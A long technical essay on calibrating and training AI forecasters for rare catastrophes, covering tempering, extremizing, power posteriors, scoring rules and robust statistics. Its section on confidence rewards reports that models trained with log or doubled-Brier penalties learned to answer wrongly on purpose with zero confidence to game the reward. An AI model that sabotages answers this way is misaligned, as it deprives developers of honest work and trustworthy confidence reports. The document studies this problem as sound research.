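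This procedure can fail badly with rare events. Mattei and Loureiro show that if the model's favored answer was right in every case, the score keeps improving as T falls toward zero, which pushes every forecast toward 0 or 100%. They suggest never letting T go below 1. Suppose a forecaster said 1 in 10,000 on 1,000 questions. Without that limit, if no event occurred, the best-fitting T would turn all those forecasts into 0. If one event occurred, the best T would be 1.33, and if two occurred, 1.48, so the fit depends on one or two outcomes, just as the choice of ε does.

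Developers can get a steadier estimate of T from ordinary questions, but then they have to assume that the same T applies in the tail. Nel's results for Claude Opus 4.5 show how risky that assumption is. Events with forecasts averaging 5.4% happened 19.4% of the time, which implies a T of about 2.0. Events with forecasts averaging 15.1% happened 18.8% of the time, which implies a T of about 1.2. Tempering the working estimate with the first T gives 1.0%, while the second gives 0.04%, so two neighboring groups of forecasts from one model produce estimates that differ by a factor of 25.

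Platt scaling adds a second adjustable number:

new log-odds = a × (old log-odds) + b.

Here a corresponds to 1/T, and b shifts every forecast in the same direction. Tempering alone is symmetric between "yes" and "no", so at T = 2 it raises 0.01% to 0.99% and lowers 99.99% to 99.01%. A shift can correct a forecaster who underestimates the probability of every event. With a = 1 and b = ln 10, it multiplies all odds by ten. That raises 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 1,000, but it also raises 10% to 53%, so a shift that suits rare events can make ordinary forecasts far too high.

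Some researchers apply Platt scaling to the probability itself instead of the log-odds. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan and colleagues, 2026) sets the new log-odds to Ap + B, where p is the model's stated probability. As p approaches 0, the adjusted probability approaches a floor that depends only on B, so 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million become practically identical.

Dai and colleagues also tested how well a fitted correction carries over to new questions. They fitted it on resolved questions from Metaculus and the prediction market Polymarket. On later questions from the same two platforms, it improved the Brier score of the model Qwen3-32B from 0.158 to 0.142. On questions from another market, Kalshi, it worsened the score from 0.238 to 0.251. Questions about catastrophes differ from ordinary questions much more than these prediction markets differ from each other.

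Language models also have a temperature setting, which applies the same formula to next-word probabilities. Raising it makes the model choose the digits of a forecast such as "0.01%" more randomly, but it doesn't temper the forecast. It doesn't always make a whole text less predictable either. In a two-word example by Mattei and Loureiro, the first word affects how uncertain the second is, and raising the temperature over part of its range makes the text more predictable.

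### Why developers often push AI forecasts toward 0 and 1

Many developers of AI forecasters extremize their forecasts, which is the reverse of tempering. They multiply the log-odds by a number above 1, which moves the forecasts away from 50%.

The main argument for extremizing, or moving a forecast further from 50%, applies to averages of several people's forecasts. Suppose two people start at 50% and each finds separate evidence that lowers their estimate to 10%. Each piece of evidence divides the odds by nine, so someone who had both would divide them by 81 and estimate 1.2%, but the average of the two forecasts is still 10%. Extremizing the average is meant to account for the evidence the forecasters didn't share. But if both had read the same article, 10% would already be right.

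A second argument is that language models' forecasts are too cautious. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which several AI agents search the news and make separate forecasts. A supervising agent then looks into their disagreements, and the last step multiplies the log-odds by √3, or about 1.73. Applying this factor to the average of ten forecasts improved the Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076 on 498 ForecastBench questions. Fitting the factor to the benchmark itself did only slightly better, at 0.1071.

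Their examples of excessive caution are less convincing than the scores. In one, OpenAI's o3 model found that a bond index rose in about 61% of months and gave a 60% chance that it would rise over a month. The index did rise, but one outcome doesn't show that 60% was too cautious. Extremizing may help largely because the forecasts were averaged. When Alur and colleagues extremized the superforecasters' median forecasts, the best factor was 1.72, so a group of skilled people benefited from almost the same correction.

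Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) later found the opposite effect in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, when they applied the factor of √3 to forecasts by GPT-5.1 with web search. On 1,587 newer ForecastBench questions, the Brier score worsened by 1.7%, from 0.1517 to 0.1542. One likely reason is that they extremized single forecasts, which magnifies random errors that averaging ten forecasts would have reduced. The model and the questions also differed, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

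Yuan and colleagues also tried several kinds of shrinkage, which pull forecasts toward a chosen value. They grouped each question with logically related ones, such as its opposite, and pulled each forecast toward the group's average. The basic version improved the Brier score by 0.9%, and a version that allowed for different amounts of noise in each forecast improved it by 1.6%. Doing the same on the log-odds scale worsened the score by 2.3%. Pulling every forecast toward a probability of 0 improved it by 1.2%. Averaging ten runs of the model improved it by 6.6%, much more than any of these methods. None of the versions pulled forecasts toward 50%, so the study didn't test tempering directly.

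In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) tested a form of tempering that averages the log-odds from five runs of a model and pulls the result toward 50%, more strongly when the runs disagree. When Murphy chose the strength of this pull by testing on held-out questions, the best setting was no tempering. Platt scaling gave no clear overall improvement for Gemini 3.1 Pro either, although it had given small gains for an earlier model, Kimi K2.5.

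These results suggest that a developer should test a correction on the exact system that will use it, averaging the same number of runs. They provide almost no evidence about forecasts near 1 in 10,000. Murphy's agents couldn't submit such a forecast, because the system raised anything below 2% to 2%.

### What extremizing does to a small probability

Multiplying the log-odds of the working estimate by √3 changes them from −9.21 to −15.95. This lowers the forecast by a factor of almost 850, from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 8.5 million. The same correction lowers a 30% forecast on an ordinary question to 19%.

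Extremizing a forecast of a rare catastrophe barely changes its Brier score, because that score depends on the absolute size of the error. If the correct probability is 1 in 10,000, extremizing worsens the expected Brier score by about 0.00000001. The average improvement Alur and colleagues found per benchmark question would outweigh the combined loss on 640,000 such forecasts. They report that most of their improvement came from forecasts of 20–40% and 60–80%, and that moving a correct forecast from 99.5% to 99.9% improved the score by only 0.000024. But if the catastrophe happened, extremizing would raise the log-score penalty from 9.21 to 15.95 nats.

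Extremizing can also remove a model's deliberate allowance for unknown risks. In another example from Alur and colleagues, o3 estimated the chance that a swimming record would stand for another month. It noted that the record had lasted 14 years, then lowered its forecast from 98% to 97% to allow for unlikely events it might have missed. Multiplying the log-odds by √3 turns the remaining 3% chance of a new record into 0.24%. The month included the Paris Olympics, so some allowance was reasonable.

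The derivation of √3 doesn't support using it this way. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, studied experts who forecast a quantity such as economic growth, and assumed that each additional expert's information adds less than the one before. They looked for the rule that guarantees the largest share of the improvement available to someone with all the experts' information. With seven experts, plain averaging guarantees about 25% of that improvement. Moving the average away from the prior, the value expected before anyone has specific evidence, raises the guarantee to about 31%. The factor by which they multiply the average's distance from the prior approaches √3 as the number of experts grows. If growth is normally 3% and a large panel's forecasts average 2%, the adjusted forecast is about 1.3%.

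Neyman and Roughgarden's rule therefore moves a forecast away from the prior, whereas the AIA Forecaster moves it away from 50%. For rare events, these can be opposite directions. Suppose a hazard's base rate is 1 in 100,000 and two forecasters each have independent evidence that makes it ten times more likely. Both say 1 in 10,000. Someone with all the evidence would say about 1 in 1,000, but extremizing away from 50% gives 1 in 8.5 million. If the base rate were instead 1 in 1,000 and each piece of evidence made the event ten times less likely, the combined answer would be 1 in 100,000. Extremizing away from 50% would then move the forecast in the right direction, but the result would be about 85 times too low.

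Applying Neyman and Roughgarden's formula directly to the probabilities doesn't fix this. With a prior of 1 in 1,000 and an average forecast of 1 in 10,000, a factor of √3 gives a negative probability. The safest course is to leave catastrophe questions out of any extremizing step or, if a system already extremizes them, to publish the forecasts from before that step.

### Discounting the evidence instead of the forecast

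An agency that distrusts the evidence behind a forecast can reduce the weight of that evidence and recalculate. In Bayesian statistics, a forecaster starts with a prior distribution and multiplies it by the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data under each hypothesis. Rescaling the result gives the updated beliefs, called the posterior. A power posterior raises the likelihood to a power η first:

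posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^η.

With η = 1, this is ordinary Bayesian updating. With η = 0, the data have no effect and the forecaster keeps the prior.

Suppose an engineer has no idea how often a system fails and treats every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n trials without a failure, the estimated probability of failure on the next trial is 1/(n + 2), so a run of 9,998 successes gives 1 in 10,000. If the true rate is r, the probability of such a run is (1−r)^9998. Raising that probability to the power ½ gives (1−r)^4999, which is equivalent to seeing half as many trials and raises the estimate to 1 in 5,001.

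Tempering the final forecast with T = 2 would have given 1 in 101, about 50 times higher. To get the same figure by discounting the trials, the engineer would have to count every hundred trials as roughly one.

Halving the log-odds gives the same answer as halving the weight of the evidence only when the forecaster starts at 50% and the evidence bears directly on whether the event will happen. If the forecaster starts from a base rate, halving the weight of the evidence moves the estimate back toward that base rate. Suppose the base rate is 1 in 1,000 and the evidence lowers the estimate to 1 in 10,000. Halving the weight of the evidence gives about 1 in 3,200, the geometric average of the two figures. For a catastrophe with a credible base rate, this is easier to defend than tempering toward 50%, because nobody thought the event had an even chance of happening.

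Statisticians developed power posteriors partly because ordinary Bayesian updating can go wrong when none of the models under consideration is true. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) showed in experiments with simple regression problems that the posterior could fail to settle on the best available model. Their remedy, SafeBayes, learns η from the data and tends to choose a small value when the ordinary posterior remains spread over several models. Other researchers have proposed different ways to choose η, and *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) compares them.

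η is hard to learn from data when every outcome is the same. The engineer's 9,998 successes don't show whether the tests were independent, so η has to be based on how the engineer ran them. If the engineer ran each test twice with identical inputs, there were only 4,999 different tests, and η should be ½.

Discounting in this way doesn't protect against the possibility that the tests were irrelevant. If there is a 1% chance that they are irrelevant to real use, the engineer has to return to the prior estimate of 50% in that 1% of cases. The overall probability is 0.51%, the same as mixing with ε = 0.01. Halving the weight of every trial raises the estimate only to 0.02%, because it still counts thousands of tests as evidence of safety even if they are irrelevant.

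## Bounded scoring rules and what they teach a forecaster

Tempering and mixing change a forecast after someone has made it. A developer can also change what a forecaster learns by choosing the score used in training. A bounded score such as Brier limits the penalty for any single forecast. This limit mainly protects the training process from extreme penalties, but it gives the forecaster less reason than the log score does to avoid understating a small probability.

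### Scores as collections of decisions

Suppose a safeguard would prevent a loss and costs a fraction t of that loss. Buying it makes sense if the probability of the loss is at least t, so a planner who trusts a forecast p buys whenever p ≥ t. As a share of the loss, the avoidable cost is 1−t if the planner doesn't buy and the event happens, and t if the planner buys and it doesn't happen.

Schervish (1989) showed that, apart from technical exceptions, every proper scoring rule for a yes-or-no event is a weighted total of these costs over all values of t. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) gives the formula, citing Schervish and Buja and colleagues (2005). The weight function ω(t) sets how much each value of t counts. If the event happens, a forecast of p was too low for every t above p. If it doesn't, the planner wasted money at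 every t up to p. The penalties are therefore

event happens: ∫ ω(t)(1−t) dt, from p to 1;

event doesn't happen: ∫ ω(t) t dt, from 0 to p.

A constant weight of 2 gives the Brier score, with a loss of (1−p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't. A weight of 1/(t(1−t)) gives the log score, with corresponding losses of −ln p and −ln(1−p).

The Brier score gives only a thousandth of its total weight to safeguards that cost less than a thousandth of the loss. Under the log score, if the event happens, cost-to-loss ratios between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 contribute 2.30 nats to the penalty, as much as those between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. Many safeguards against catastrophe are cheap compared with the loss, so the log score's weights suit these decisions better.

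*Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) quotes the objection that the log score implies "small differences between small probabilities should be taken very seriously". The objection is reasonable for rain forecasts, but someone deciding whether to spend money on a risk mainly needs the forecast to distinguish 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 10,000.

### When the largest penalty is finite

Whether a score is bounded for low forecasts depends on how fast ω(t) grows as t approaches 0. Suppose it behaves like t^(−a) there. If the event happens, the part of the penalty that comes from small values of t is roughly

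∫ t^(−a) dt = (constant − p^(1−a)) / (1−a).

As the forecast p approaches 0, p^(1−a) shrinks to 0 if a is below 1 and grows without limit if a is above 1. At a = 1 the integral is a logarithm, which also grows without limit. The penalty for calling an event impossible is therefore finite if a is below 1, as in the Brier score (a = 0), and infinite otherwise, as in the log score (a = 1).

Many rules lie in between. With ω(t) = 1/√t, which has a = ½, the penalty is 4/3 − 2√p + ⅔p^1.5 if the event happens and ⅔p^1.5 if it doesn't. Robust statistics has a related family, based on the density power divergence. Developers have a lot of freedom in choosing a rule. *A simple integral representation of single-event scoring rules* (2026) proves that any penalty for when the event happens can be part of a proper rule if it never rises as the forecast rises and is finite for forecasts strictly between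 0 and 1.

Clipping also fits this description. A log score clipped at 0.001 and 0.999 has zero weight outside those limits, so it can't distinguish between forecasts below 0.001.

### What the bound costs in the tail

Suppose the true probability is p and the forecaster reports q. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) gives a formula for the increase in expected penalty, which amounts to integrating ω(t)|t−p| over t between q and p. The planner makes the wrong decision only for safeguards whose t lies in that range.

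| | Brier | ω(t) = 1/√t | Log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest penalty if the event happens | 1 | 1.33 | No limit |
| Extra penalty, if it happens, for saying 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000 | 0.0018 | 0.043 | 2.30 |
| Expected loss if the truth is 1% and the forecast 0.1% | 0.000081 | 0.00072 | 0.014 |
| Expected loss if the truth is 50% and the forecast 40% | 0.010 | 0.0076 | 0.020 |

The scores use different units, so the last two rows are best compared within each column. The Brier score penalizes the ten-point error on an ordinary question 123 times as much as the tenfold error about a 1% risk. Under the log score, the ratio is only 1.5. Under the intermediate rule it is about 11, so a bounded score can give tail errors more relative weight than Brier does.

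The difference is even larger in the signal that corrects a model during training. Many networks calculate log-odds first and then convert them to a probability. When an event happens, the training algorithm raises the log-odds in proportion to the size of the penalty's slope with respect to them, which is 1−p for the log score and 2p(1−p)² for the Brier score. At the working estimate of 1 in 10,000, the slopes are 0.9999 and 0.0002 in size, so the Brier signal is 5,000 times weaker.

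Suppose a model assigns a probability of 1 in 10,000 to each of 1,000 events, and one of them happens. After subtracting the small downward pushes from the other 999 events, the net upward push is 0.9 under the log score and 0.00018 under the Brier score. A higher learning rate wouldn't fix the weak Brier signal, because it would also amplify the much larger Brier signals from ordinary questions.

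Language models usually write their forecasts as text, so developers train them by comparing the rewards of several sampled forecasts. If one forecast is 1 in 1,000, another is 1 in 10,000, and the event happens, their log scores differ by 2.30 and their Brier scores by 0.0018. The Brier score therefore gives a training signal about 1,300 times weaker.

Both scores are strictly proper, so a model with unlimited data and training would learn the same probabilities from either. But with the amount of training developers can afford, a Brier-trained model may never correct its smallest forecasts.

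### Rewarding the answer as well as the confidence

Developers still often train with bounded scores, partly because of a problem that arises when a model both chooses an answer and reports its confidence. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce answers like those that received high rewards. The reward is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess receives the same reward as a justified answer, and the reported confidence has no effect.

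In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) proposed reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). RLCR subtracts a Brier penalty from the usual reward, so a model that states confidence q earns 1 − (1−q)² if its answer is right and −q² if it is wrong.

If a model earns one point for a correct answer, minus the squared error of its stated confidence, its best strategy is provably to give the answer most likely to be right and state the true chance that it is right. If that chance is p, an honest model earns p − p(1−p) = p² on average, which rises with p.

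The theorem fails if the log score replaces the Brier score. An honest model then earns an average of

p + p ln p + (1−p) ln(1−p).

An honest attempt with a 30% chance of being right has an expected score of −0.31. A model that deliberately gives a wrong answer and states a confidence of 0 scores 0, because its confidence is perfectly calibrated. Answering wrongly on purpose therefore scores better on average than an honest attempt whenever the chance of being right is below about 65%.

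More generally, suppose a correct answer earns λ and the penalty is S(q,1) if the answer is right and S(q,0) if it is wrong. A small increase in p then changes an honest model's average reward at the rate

λ − S(p,1) + S(p,0).

A better answer always earns at least as high a reward as a worse one only if S(p,1) − S(p,0) never exceeds λ, the reward for a correct answer. For the Brier score, the difference is 1−2p, which is at most 1, so λ = 1 is enough. For the log score, it is ln((1−p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches 0. To preserve the incentive for answers with as little as a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right, λ would have to be at least 9.21, the absolute value of the working estimate's log-odds.

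Damani and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs from many questions to give the model reason to be unsure. They measured expected calibration error by sorting answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy. The error was 0.37 with ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.03 with RLCR, and accuracy was nearly the same (63.0% and 62.1%). On six other sets of questions, the average error was 0.46 with ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.21 with RLCR, which is still large.

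The improvement came mainly from the reward. When Damani and colleagues prompted the ordinarily trained model to analyze its uncertainty, its error fell only to 0.34, whereas RLCR had an error of 0.09 even without that analysis.

These figures provide almost no evidence about rare events. Most of the RLCR model's stated confidences were between 40% and 80%. Expected calibration error also barely reflects mistakes at very low probabilities. If a model always assigned a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the true rate was 1 in 1,000, its error would be 0.0009, far lower than RLCR's 0.03.

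Damani and colleagues tested the sabotage prediction by asking a model to guess which of five options would be drawn next, after showing it at most five earlier draws. The model could also give an invalid answer. With the log score, it learned to give the invalid answer with confidence 0 almost every time, so its accuracy was 0 and its calibration was perfect. With the Brier score, it got 34.4% right and had a calibration error of 0.02.

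On HotpotQA, however, the model trained with the log score didn't learn to exploit the incentive to answer wrongly. Its accuracy was 59.5% and its calibration error 0.07, both somewhat worse than RLCR's.

### Fixing the answer first

In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) kept the log score and avoided the sabotage problem by having the model answer first, then training only the confidence it attaches to that answer. A wrong answer can then no longer earn extra reward, so the reward doesn't need to be bounded to prevent sabotage, although they still clipped it at 0.001.

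The calibration error of a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters fell from 0.35 to 0.02 on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, and its accuracy stayed at 63%. The improvement carried over to medical exam questions, where the error fell from 0.45 to 0.11, but not to commonsense questions, where it went from 0.28 to 0.29.

Bani-Harouni and colleagues acknowledge that the reward is flat below the clip, but argue that the effect is minor when the clip is small enough. That is true for trivia, but a clip of 0.001 is ten times the working estimate of 0.0001, so the estimate falls where the reward is flat.

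The answer scale is a tighter restriction, because the model can state its confidence only as a whole number from 0 to 10, with each step worth 10%. Under the clipped reward, answering 0 scores better on average than answering 1 whenever the chance of being right is below about 2.2%. An answer of 0 can therefore stand for any probability from zero to roughly 1 in 45.

In both studies, a separate tool trained to estimate the model's chance of being right did about as well as the reward-trained model on familiar questions. A classifier that read the ordinarily trained model's HotpotQA answers had an error of 0.07. A small network that read the Llama model's internal activations on TriviaQA had an error of 0.019, slightly better than Rewarding Doubt's 0.023. The reward-trained models usually did better on unfamiliar questions. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026)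 recommends comparing the two approaches with the same model, data and computing budget.

### Which rewards a model can exploit

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out the exact conditions under which a model can't raise its expected reward by deliberately answering wrong. A correct answer with confidence c earns f(c), and a wrong one earns g(c). These rewards must come from a proper scoring rule, and when confidence is almost zero, a correct answer must earn at least as much as a wrong one.

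A bounded score can fail this second condition. If a correct answer earns 1 point but the developer doubles the Brier penalty, a correct answer given with confidence near 0 scores about 1 − 2 = −1, while a wrong one scores about 0. An honest model with probability p of being right averages p(2p−1), so it would score higher by deliberately answering wrong whenever p is below 50%. Shrinking the log score can also make it fairly safe. Dividing it by ln 202 (about 5.3) leaves an incentive to give worse answers only when the chance of being right is below 1 in 203.

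Tan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model with each reward. The table gives its accuracy on their version of HotpotQA with some sources removed.

| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and Brier (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and doubled Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness and log | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
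| Correctness and log divided by 5.3 | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% |

With the doubled Brier penalty, the model lost about a sixth of its accuracy on easy questions and more than half on hard ones, which is consistent with it giving up where it was least likely to be right. Near the end of training, it answered some questions with "Unknown" and a confidence of 0. On DeepMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, accuracy fell to almost zero under either the doubled Brier or the full log reward. But the doubled Brier reward did little harm on BigMath, another set of mathematics problems, so testing a reward on one dataset may not reveal that a model can exploit it.

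The second condition limits only the penalty for a correct answer with low confidence, so the penalty for a wrong answer with high confidence can be unlimited. In one of Tan and colleagues' rewards, a correct answer with confidence c earns c, and a wrong one earns c + ln(1−c). Its weight function, 1/(1−t), is nearly constant at low confidence, like the Brier score's, and grows without limit at high confidence, like the log score's.

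This matters for catastrophes because a model can express the working estimate as 99.99% confidence in the answer "no catastrophe this year". If a catastrophe happens, RLCR's reward is about −1.0 and the hybrid reward is −8.2. A developer can therefore remove the incentive for sabotage and still heavily penalize extreme overconfidence about safety. But the hybrid may make training harder. On DeepMath's easy problems, the model trained with the hybrid got 33% right, compared with 51% for RLCR. On the other datasets, the hybrid's accuracy was close to RLCR's.

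### Rewards that lean toward caution

A proper score can punish overestimates and underestimates of the same size differently. If an event has a 1% chance, reporting 0.5% or 1.5% instead of 1% raises the expected Brier penalty by the same amount. Under the log score, reporting 0.5% raises the expected penalty by 0.0019 nats, while reporting 1.5% raises it by 0.0010, because the log score weights errors more heavily at probabilities closer to zero. The best report is still 1% under either score, but a forecaster who can't estimate the chance exactly does better under the log score by erring on the high side.

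Tan and colleagues used this principle to build two families of rewards for confidence in answers. The first has weights proportional to 1/(1+kt), which fall as t rises, so it penalizes overstated confidence less than understated confidence. The second has weights proportional to 1/(1+k(1−t)), which rise with t, so it penalizes overstated confidence more. In both families, a larger k increases the difference between the two penalties. The hybrid reward favors underconfidence most, while a reward for correctness alone does not penalize overconfidence.

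Tan and colleagues trained three small models with rewards from across this range, and the models' errors were mostly in the predicted direction. Rewarding correctness alone produced the most overconfidence, and the models became less overconfident as the rewards moved toward the other end of the range. The exception was a Qwen 3 model on DeepMath, and they attribute this to the model's many badly formatted answers.

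A developer worried about overconfidence in safety could use such a reward and keep it proper, whereas uniform mixing and tempering move even a correct forecast away from the truth. However, the size of the lean depends on how imperfect the training is, so the developer can't calculate it from the formula the way they could with a mixing weight. Tan and colleagues' tests also covered only questions with known answers.

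### Training on real events

A model that forecasts whether an outside event will happen outputs only a probability, so it has no separate answer that it could get wrong on purpose. RLCR's argument for a bounded score therefore doesn't apply. The remaining argument is that unlimited penalties could make training unstable.

*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument for the Brier score, which caps how much any single reward can vary. Under the log score, the instability comes from overconfident forecasts, which are the ones that most need correcting. A calibrated forecaster's penalty has a small variance, 0.43 for events with a 10% chance and only 0.008 for events with a 1 in 10,000 chance, because large penalties are so rare. The variance is 1.9 for a forecaster who says 1 in a million about events that happen 1%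 of the time, and infinite for one who says 0.

Turtel and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 Polymarket questions, then added 100,000 automatically generated ones. On 1,265 later questions, the untrained model had a Brier score of 0.215. The best version, which combined seven forecasts per question, scored 0.190, and the market prices scored 0.151.

One version of the training produced severe overconfidence. For a question about whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event, the model's reasoning put the chance at "almost zero", and its final forecast was 0.000. In that version, 39.3% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1.

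The cause was a step in the training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The algorithm samples several forecasts for the same question, subtracts their average reward from each forecast's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose an event has a 10% chance, and half the forecasts are 5% and half are 15%. If the event happens, the higher forecasts score better by 0.18 under the Brier score. If it doesn't, the lower ones score better by 0.02. These advantages balance exactly when weighted by how often each outcome occurs (0.1 × 0.18 = 0.9 × 0.02).

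Dividing by the standard deviation makes the two advantages the same size, so the more common outcome has the larger effect on training. In their paper on AlphaBet, a forecasting agent trained on Polymarket events, Ye and colleagues give a formula for the distorted target when the group of samples is large. In this example, the target is 1.2% instead of 10%, and it falls further as the forecasts fall. The unbounded log score gives 1.1%, so removing the bound doesn't help.

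When Turtel and colleagues left out the division, the share of forecasts below 10% or above 90% fell from 39.3% to 7.9%. Ye and colleagues tested the same change under both the Brier and log scores. With the division, both scores got steadily worse during training, mainly because the forecasts became too extreme. The share of questions on which the model favored the right outcome hardly changed, so a developer who checked only that share would miss the problem.

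A forecast of exactly 0 is also hard to unlearn. If the true chance is 1 in 1,000, forecasting 0 instead worsens the average Brier score by only one millionth. If every sampled forecast is 0, all the rewards are equal, so subtracting their average leaves no training signal under either score. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that repeated training on the same outcomes can push forecasts toward 0% or 100%, and suggests stopping early. Turtel and colleagues showed their model each question only once.

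Developers have trained forecasters successfully with both kinds of score. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system that trains agents on new events every day with a Brier reward. Accuracy on a fixed set of 500 questions generally rose over eight days of training. In *Future-as-Label* (2026), Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues used a log reward to train Qwen3-32B on 5,120 questions generated from news articles. On 293 Metaculus questions, the model's Brier score improved from 0.247 to 0.179 and its calibration error fell from 0.22 to 0.10. The two systems differ in model, data and search tools, so we can't tell from their results which score is better.

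Training with a bounded score can also improve the log score. Ye and colleagues trained AlphaBet's main version with the Brier score, and its average log score on held-out events went from 0.73 nats worse than the market's to 0.40 nats worse, though most of that gain could come from ordinary questions.

None of these experiments shows whether a model can learn to tell 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 10,000. The Brier score barely rewards the distinction, and *Future-as-Label* clips probabilities at 0.001 in its log reward, so both forecasts score the same. Lowering that clip to one in a million would give them different scores, but a model would still need tens of thousands of cases with such low probabilities to learn the difference, even with a loss designed for rare events.

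## What robust statistics protects against

A loss designed for rare events would have to give surprising outcomes more weight, but statisticians have mostly worked on giving them less. Robust statistics is the study of methods that stay stable when some of the data don't follow the assumed model. These methods are typically meant to keep a few bad records from distorting an estimate. In catastrophe forecasting, the record that looks wrong may be the only evidence of what can happen, and discounting it will make a low estimate even lower.

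### Contamination, influence and breakdown

The standard model of bad data comes from Huber's *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, published in 1964 and reprinted in 1992. In the version that *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination* (2025) gives, errors follow the distribution

F = (1−ε)Φ + εH.

Here Φ is the standard normal distribution, H is an unknown distribution, and ε is the share of cases that come from H. Suppose ε is 0.01 and H is a normal distribution ten times as wide as Φ. The chance of a value above 1 rises only from 15.9% to 16.2%, but the chance of a value above 5 rises from 3 in 10 million to about 3 in 1,000, and nearly all of it comes from H.

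The influence function measures how far a tiny amount of contamination at one point moves an estimate, divided by that amount. The standard normal distribution has a mean and median of 0. If 1% of the probability moves to the value 1,000, the mean becomes 10 and the median 0.013. If it moves to one million instead, the mean becomes 10,000 and the median is still 0.013. The mean's influence function is therefore unbounded, while the median's is bounded. Huber's estimators lie between the two, treating observations near the center as the mean does but limiting the influence of distant ones. This protection makes estimates somewhat less precise when the data are clean. On normal data, the median needs about 57% more observations than the mean to be equally precise.

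The breakdown point is the smallest share of the data that someone would have to corrupt to push an estimate arbitrarily far. Suppose ten AI incidents cost $1 million, $2 million and so on up to $10 million. The mean and median are both $5.5 million. If the largest figure were $100 billion instead, the mean would rise to about $10 billion and the median would stay the same. Someone could push the mean arbitrarily far by corrupting one of the ten records, but would have to corrupt five to do the same to the median. *A theoretical framework for M-posteriors* (2025) notes that one half is the highest breakdown point possible for any estimate of the center that shifts along with the data.

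The breakdown point marks only where the error becomes unlimited, so an estimator with a high breakdown point can still make large errors. The review *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (2024) suggests that accuracy under a given ε may be a more general measure of robustness. Another weakness is that the limit of one half applies to whole records. *Propagation of outliers in multivariate data* (Yohai, 2009) studies data in which each measurement can go wrong separately. If an incident record has 20 fields and each has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, about 64% of records will contain at least one error, which is above the limit.

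### When the outlier is the evidence

According to Yohai, most robust procedures identify the outlying cases and reduce their weight. That is sensible if the $100 billion incident is a typing error, but if it really happened, an insurer that set its premiums by the median would go bankrupt.

The problem is worse for a yes-or-no event. Suppose a catastrophe happened in 1 of 10,000 cases, and we record that case as 1 and the others as 0. The average is 1 in 10,000, but the median is 0. An average that leaves out the highest 1% of values is also 0, as it would be for any event that happens less than 1% of the time.

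An analyst also can't reliably clean the data first and then use ordinary methods. Loh warns in lecture notes on robust estimation that outliers are hard to recognize without a robust estimate to compare them with, and that several outliers can hide one another. In the ten-incident example, the $100 billion loss is only 2.85 standard deviations above the mean because it inflates the standard deviation. A rule that rejects values more than three standard deviations from the mean can never reject anything in a sample of ten. The analyst has to investigate the incident itself to find out whether the loss was an error.

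*Robust Statistics meets elicitability* (2024) points out that researchers have mostly used robust methods to fit models, and have given less attention to validating the results on data that may also contain outliers. If an agency discounts outliers in both the training data and the test data, a forecaster who ignores catastrophes will pass the test.

Much of the theory also assumes that H is symmetric, so that contamination is as likely to push values down as up, but disasters only push losses up.

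### From the log score to the quadratic score

The density power divergence, which Basu and colleagues introduced in 1998, shows how a scoring rule can discount surprises. If a forecaster gives a quantity the probability density f and the outcome is x, the penalty is

∫ f^(1+β) − (1 + 1/β) f(x)^β.

For a yes-or-no event, f is the probability of each outcome and the integral becomes a sum. As β approaches 0, the penalty becomes the log score, apart from a constant. At β = 1 it is the quadratic score, which for a yes-or-no event is twice the Brier score, again apart from a constant. Fitting a model with this penalty multiplies the pull each observation would have under the log score by f(x)^β, so observations that are less likely under the model get less weight.

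| β | Weight if the model gave the outcome 50% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (log score) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 1 (quadratic score) | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

The last row is why the Brier score gives such a weak training signal at 1 in 10,000. This weak signal is an advantage for someone who regards surprises as errors.

The penalty is still proper for every β, because the integral compensates for the weights. The harm comes when a model is too rigid to fit both the ordinary data and the outlier.

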